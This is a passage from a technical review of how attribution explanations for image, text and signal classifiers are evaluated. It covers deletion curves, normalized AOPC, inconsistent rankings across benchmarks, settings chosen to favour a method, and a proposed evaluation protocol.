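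- CP-Entropy uses exp(H), where H is the entropy of the squared coefficients after rescaling them to sum to 1. This is roughly the number of coefficients that share the energy, counted in the explanation's own space.
- CP-ℓ1 uses the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, also in the explanation's own space.
- CP-ℓ1 Pixel uses the sum of absolute pixel values, whatever space the mask was in.

A mask that keeps the full class probability with 20% of the information scores 5.

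On 500 ImageNet photographs classified by a ResNet-18, ShearletX had a higher average CP score on all three measures than both a smooth pixel mask limited to 20% of the image area and WaveletX, which optimises the same objective over wavelets. ShearletX also scored higher than smooth pixel masks at area limits of 5% and 10% and on a second classifier.

A pixel mask without any smoothness constraint had the highest CP-Entropy. Kolek and colleagues disqualify it because it creates false edges. Their hallucination score is the number of edge pixels that appear only in the explanation, divided by the number of edge pixels in the original image, and the unconstrained mask scored extremely badly on it. The disqualification is reasonable, but CP-Entropy alone does not favour shearlets over pixels, because ShearletX scores higher only when the pixel mask has to be smooth.

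Kolek and colleagues argue that measuring information in each explanation's own space allows for the fact that wavelets and shearlets represent images with fewer large coefficients, but this can overcorrect. In the energy model, a pure tone of 100 samples has all its energy in one frequency coefficient, so the only useful mask keeps that coefficient and has a CP-Entropy of 1. In time, the energy is spread over the equivalent of about 74 samples. A mask that keeps only the strongest sample retains 2% of the output and 1/74 of the information, so its score is about 1.5, higher than that of the frequency mask, which reproduces the signal perfectly.

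The entropy measure can rise when a mask removes a coefficient. If three coefficients hold 90%, 5% and 5% of the energy, deleting the largest leaves two equal ones, and the "retained information" rises to 135%. This would affect wavelet or shearlet masks that drop a dominant coarse coefficient.

CP-ℓ1 Pixel measures every explanation in the same units, but dimming the image can raise the score. Halving the brightness of every pixel halves the denominator, so this mask would score 2 with a classifier that ignores brightness, even though it selects nothing. The measure also favours ShearletX and WaveletX over the smooth pixel mask, because only their objectives penalise the same pixel sum. Since the three measures have different biases, ShearletX's lead on all of them is stronger evidence than its lead on any one.

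Dividing by information also favours extreme masks. A mask that keeps 10% of the class probability and 1% of the information scores 10, twice as much as one that keeps all of the probability and 20% of the information. Reporting probability and information separately would avoid this.

Kolek and colleagues also drew insertion and deletion curves for ShearletX in two spaces, using 50 photographs and three classifiers. In the first version, they changed shearlet coefficients for ShearletX and pixels for IG, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation. ShearletX's insertion curve rose fastest, then collapsed once the test reached coefficients that the mask had left unordered. In the second, they tested every method on pixels, ranking those for ShearletX by their magnitude in the ShearletX picture. ShearletX had the best insertion curve on two of the three classifiers and was competitive, but not the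 best, on deletion. The second version compares the methods more fairly, although it tests a pixel ranking derived from ShearletX instead of the shearlet mask. The two versions also used different replacement values and penalty weights, so the change of space does not account for the whole difference.

### Rescaling by the achievable range

The vertical axis has a similar problem, which researchers have studied mainly in comparisons between language models. Their usual score is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the average fall in output over all N deletion steps:

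AOPC(r) = (1/N) Σᵢ [f(x) − f(x without the first i features of r)]

where r is the order of removal. A high value is good when the most important features go first.

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best achievable AOPC depends on the model. One linear model has weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and another has 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. When all four inputs are 1, both models output 1, and multiplying each weight by its input gives the exact attributions. Yet removing features in the correct order gives an AOPC of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second relies on fewer features.

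Their remedy is to find the lowest value L and the highest value U that any order can reach for that model and input, then rescale:

NAOPC(r) = (AOPC(r) − L) / (U − L)

The printed equation subtracts U in the numerator, but the paper's algorithm subtracts L, as here. Both linear models now score 1.

Finding L and U exactly requires trying all N! orders. Edin and colleagues approximate them with a beam search:

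1. Start with an empty order.
2. Extend each order in the current set by every feature it does not yet contain, and run the model on each result.
3. Keep the B orders with the largest total fall in output so far.
4. Repeat until the orders contain every feature, and divide the best total by N to get U.
5. Run the search again, keeping the smallest totals, to get L.

The beam search takes on the order of B·N² model evaluations. Edin and colleagues chose the beam size B by doubling it until the limits stopped changing. A beam size of 5 was enough for most of their datasets, but the news dataset AG-News needed 1,000. They suspect that some features in AG-News matter only when several are removed together, which a narrow beam can miss. If the beam misses the best order, the estimated range is too narrow, and a good attribution can score above 1.

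The study tested eight attribution methods on twelve language models and five text datasets. On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit on the score was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first model and poor for the second. The table gives Kendall rank correlations between raw and normalised scores, where 1 means that normalising left the order unchanged.

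| Dataset | Models, most important first | Models, least important first | Methods, most important first | Methods, least important first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalising mostly changed the ranking of models and had little effect on the ranking of methods within a model. SNLI is an exception when the least important features are removed first, although Edin and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent across all datasets. The changes are also modest on Yelp, SST-2 and IMDB when the most important features are removed first.

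Within one model and one input, normalising cannot change the order of methods, because it shifts and scales every method's score by the same amounts. The small changes in the last two columns come from averaging, because inputs with a narrow range count for more after rescaling.

Changing the feature space has the same effect on the score as changing the model. A test over frequencies involves different features and different interactions between them, so its limits differ too. For a deletion AUC, where low is good, the same rescaling is

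normalised score = (worst AUC − AUC) / (worst AUC − best AUC)

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Deletion space | AUC | Best order | Worst order | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Fourier | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The Fourier method has the better raw AUC, but the pixel method comes much closer to the best ranking in its own space. Almost any order of frequencies would have scored well here.

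### What rescaling leaves unrepaired

A normalised score of 0.5 is not necessarily chance level. For a linear model it is, but interactions between features shift it. Edin and colleagues use two models that differ only in their logic:

- f₃ = 0.7(x₁ OR x₂) + 0.3(x₃ OR x₄)
- f₄ = 0.7(x₁ AND x₂) + 0.3(x₃ AND x₄)

With four ones, AOPC ranges from 0.325 to 0.6 for the OR model and from 0.65 to 0.925 for the AND model. A random order averages 0.417 on the OR model and 0.833 on the AND model, or 0.33 and 0.67 after normalisation. A method with a normalised score of 0.5 is therefore better than random on the OR model but worse than random on the AND model. To interpret methods' scores, a benchmark needs the random order's score in each space.

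Artefacts also remain, and the search may amplify them. If a network responds erratically to inputs with missing pieces, some of the removal orders that reduce the output most will do so by provoking these responses. The artefact then raises the upper limit, and a faithful attribution appears to fall short of it.

Rescaling also doesn't show which features are worth using, because a perfect ranking scores 1 whether the features are pixels, frequencies or the coordinates of a random rotation. The normalised score measures how well a method ranks the features it is given, so it can support a claim about the method but not that frequencies explain the model better than pixels. Even the claim about the method holds only for one deletion space, since A and B can still swap ranks in another after rescaling.

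The search also takes a lot of computation for signals. With 8,000 time points and a beam of 5, B·N² is 320 million evaluations for one recording. Merging the time points into 100 groups reduces this to 50,000, but the result then applies to a ranking of groups rather than of individual time points.

### Ranking methods over many settings

No single setting is clearly the right one, so some benchmarks run many and combine the results. Evidence is mixed on how much the resulting rankings conflict.

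Duan, Li and colleagues, in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, tested eight attribution methods on convolutional image classifiers. Each of their 26 test cases combined a dataset, a network and an order of removing pixels, either most or least relevant first. They compared the methods' rankings between cases and counted a rank correlation above 0.8 as strong. Correlations were strong in only 2 of 18 comparisons between networks on the same dataset, 5 of 18 between datasets, and none of the nine between removal orders. LRP, for example, came last on ImageNet with one network but did much better with two others. Replacing pixels by ROAD's interpolation did not make the rankings more consistent in the four cases they checked. Rankings were stable only between checkpoints from the same training run.

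Their benchmark, Meta-Rank, turns the 26 rankings into one score κ per method. For each pair of methods p and q, it counts the share P of test cases in which p beats q and sets

κₚ − κ_q = log(P / (1 − P))

A method that wins 20 of 26 cases against a rival should therefore score 1.2 points higher. Eight methods give 28 such equations, so the scores can usually satisfy them only approximately. If one method wins every case against another, the log-odds are infinite and need a correction. Gradient times input came first with 2.32, followed by IG with 2.07 and DeepLIFT, a related backpropagation method, with 1.08. The plain gradient scored −0.05 and LRP scored −0.22, a difference too small to rank one above the other.

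All 26 of Duan and colleagues' test cases delete pixels, so any advantage that deletion gives to one family of methods would persist in the final score. They expect a wider range of cases to neutralise this bias, but averaging can cancel only errors that vary between cases. The leaderboard is therefore weak evidence of how the same methods would rank over frequencies.

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues varied the measure as well. Their benchmark, LATEC, covers 17 methods and 20 metrics on images, 3D volumes and point clouds, for a total of 7,560 combinations. Eleven of the metrics are meant to measure faithfulness. For each method, dataset and network, they tested whether the ranks from these eleven metrics were less spread out than random ranks would be. On images, they were less spread out in 44% of cases on average. The share was 100% for Expected Gradients,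 33% for IG and zero for occlusion. Expected Gradients averages IG over many baselines. Eleven ranks are a small sample, so the test may miss some real agreement.

In the LATEC results for images, the deletion and ROAD rankings conflict. IG ranks first on deletion and 12th on ROAD, while Grad-CAM ranks 12th on deletion and fourth on ROAD. The top six methods on ROAD are all Grad-CAM variants or attention-based methods, which produce coarse maps. This fits the bias towards smooth maps that Song and colleagues found, although the attention methods ran only on transformers and the other methods also ran on convolutional networks.

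LATEC takes the median standardised score for each dataset and network, averages these medians, and ranks the methods separately under each metric. It then reports the mean, median and standard deviation of each method's ranks, which shows how much the metrics disagree. Klein and colleagues conclude that Expected Gradients is consistently among the best on faithfulness and robustness. "Consistently" is too strong for faithfulness, where its average rank is second of 17 on images and fourth on volumes, but only about eighth of 14 on point clouds.

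Klein and colleagues also report that rankings mostly carry over between datasets and networks, which appears to contradict Duan and colleagues. Averaging may explain part of the difference. Duan and colleagues compared single test cases under one measure, while LATEC aggregates many scores before it ranks the methods, which smooths out variation. A paper with one dataset, one network and one metric is closer to the situation that Duan and colleagues studied.

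### Choosing settings to pick the winner

If rankings depend on the settings, an author who can choose the settings freely can pick ones that give the result they want. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, tested to what extent this is possible. They listed settings used in published studies: three sizes for the group of pixels removed per step, three replacements (Gaussian noise, uniform noise and blur), and attributions with or without normalisation. They then searched the 18 possible combinations for the one that most favoured one method over the other two.

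On MNIST digits, replacing uniform noise with blur moved LRP from last place to first. The table shows results on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays. Lower scores are better, but scores increase with the number of deletion steps, so they can only be compared within a row.

| Settings | LRP | Sensitivity | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
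| Chosen to favour sensitivity | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Each method ranks first under the settings chosen for it, and no single row would look unusual in a paper. The search worked less well elsewhere. On ImageNet, with only 100 photographs, sensitivity ranked first whichever method the search tried to favour.

That failure may reflect the search more than the benchmark. It maximised a difference between raw scores, which grows with the number of deletion steps, and did not look for first place directly. LRP's average rank on ImageNet over all the settings was 0.26, on a scale where first, second and third place count as 0, 0.33 and 0.67. An average below 0.33 is possible only if LRP came first in some settings. (The paper gives this average a standard deviation of zero, which cannot be right, so the inference needs some caution.)

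Those averages come from the paper's proposed remedy, Mean Resilience Rank, which ranks the methods in every setting and averages the ranks. Over all four datasets, LRP scored 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and sensitivity 0.41. The 0.02 gap between the first two is much smaller than the spread across settings. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy multiplies the computation required, that the ranks depend on which methods are compared, and that someone still has to decide which settings are acceptable.

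Comparisons across spaces leave more room for manipulation because the author also chooses the transform, its window or wavelet, and the budget. Four deletion spaces would turn the 18 combinations into 72. Even with 18, if three methods were equally good and the settings independent, a given method would have a 99.9% chance of winning at least one combination. Real settings are correlated, which lowers this figure, but selective reporting remains easy and can happen without intent to deceive.

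### A protocol assembled from these parts

The following protocol combines ideas from different sources. No source proposes it as a whole, and nobody has tested whether it produces more reliable rankings than existing benchmarks.

1. State the question and fix the settings before looking at the results. The question may concern the method, the space or the pair. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution, and the feature space and deletion space belong beside those items. This step needs no computing, but it gives up the freedom to promote an unexpected result to the main finding.

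2. Score every method in every deletion space where its scores can be carried over. For IG and gradient times input, a linear transform of the signal and the slopes is enough and costs almost nothing. Ma and colleagues carry scores over by adding them up within cells or channels, which is also cheap but works only when one unit contains the other. Sampling methods such as RISE have to run again in each space, with thousands of masks per input. Learned masks are slow too, at 54 seconds per image for ShearletX compared with 0.3 for IG. Some cells will stay empty, since Grad-CAM has no natural version over frequencies.

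3. Include random orderings in each space. *Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis* (2026) illustrates why. It tested images of mineral grains under two kinds of polarised light, using a score for which higher is better. Random order alone scored 0.145 under one kind of light and 0.183 under the other. The study could not establish a ranking of attribution procedures, or show that any of them was equivalent to random order. Each random ordering costs as much as one more method, and several are necessary to estimate its spread. An ordering by coefficient size is a useful further control, because it came close to the best frequency method in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

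4. Match budgets. Plot each curve against both the share of features and the share of energy, where energy is comparable. The same model outputs serve for both plots if the test records them at enough points, so the extra cost is small. Then rescale by the best and worst orders, using groups of features to keep the search affordable.

5. Vary the baseline, with at least one replacement from each of the main families. Four baselines multiply the number of deletion runs by four. Attributions that use a baseline of their own, such as IG, should either keep it fixed throughout or change it together with the test's baseline, and the report should specify which.

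6. Publish the whole table with uncertainty. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), a benchmark of explanations for very large images, gives the paired difference between its method and each competitor on the same inputs, with a 95% interval from resampling those inputs. It also corrects its significance tests for making 12 comparisons. For recordings by 60 speakers, the resampling should draw whole speakers, because recordings of one voice are not independent. A larger table requires a stricter correction, so small differences need more inputs to be detectable.

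Searching for the achievable range takes far more computation than the rest of the comparison. Suppose a study compares six methods and one random ordering in four spaces with four baselines, using 100 deletion steps and 500 inputs. The deletion curves require 5.6 million model evaluations. Finding both limits of the range with a beam of 5 over 100 groups would require about 800 million. The study could instead run the search on 20 inputs, which would take 32 million evaluations, and use only the random ordering as a reference for the other 480, but its estimate of the range would be much less certain.
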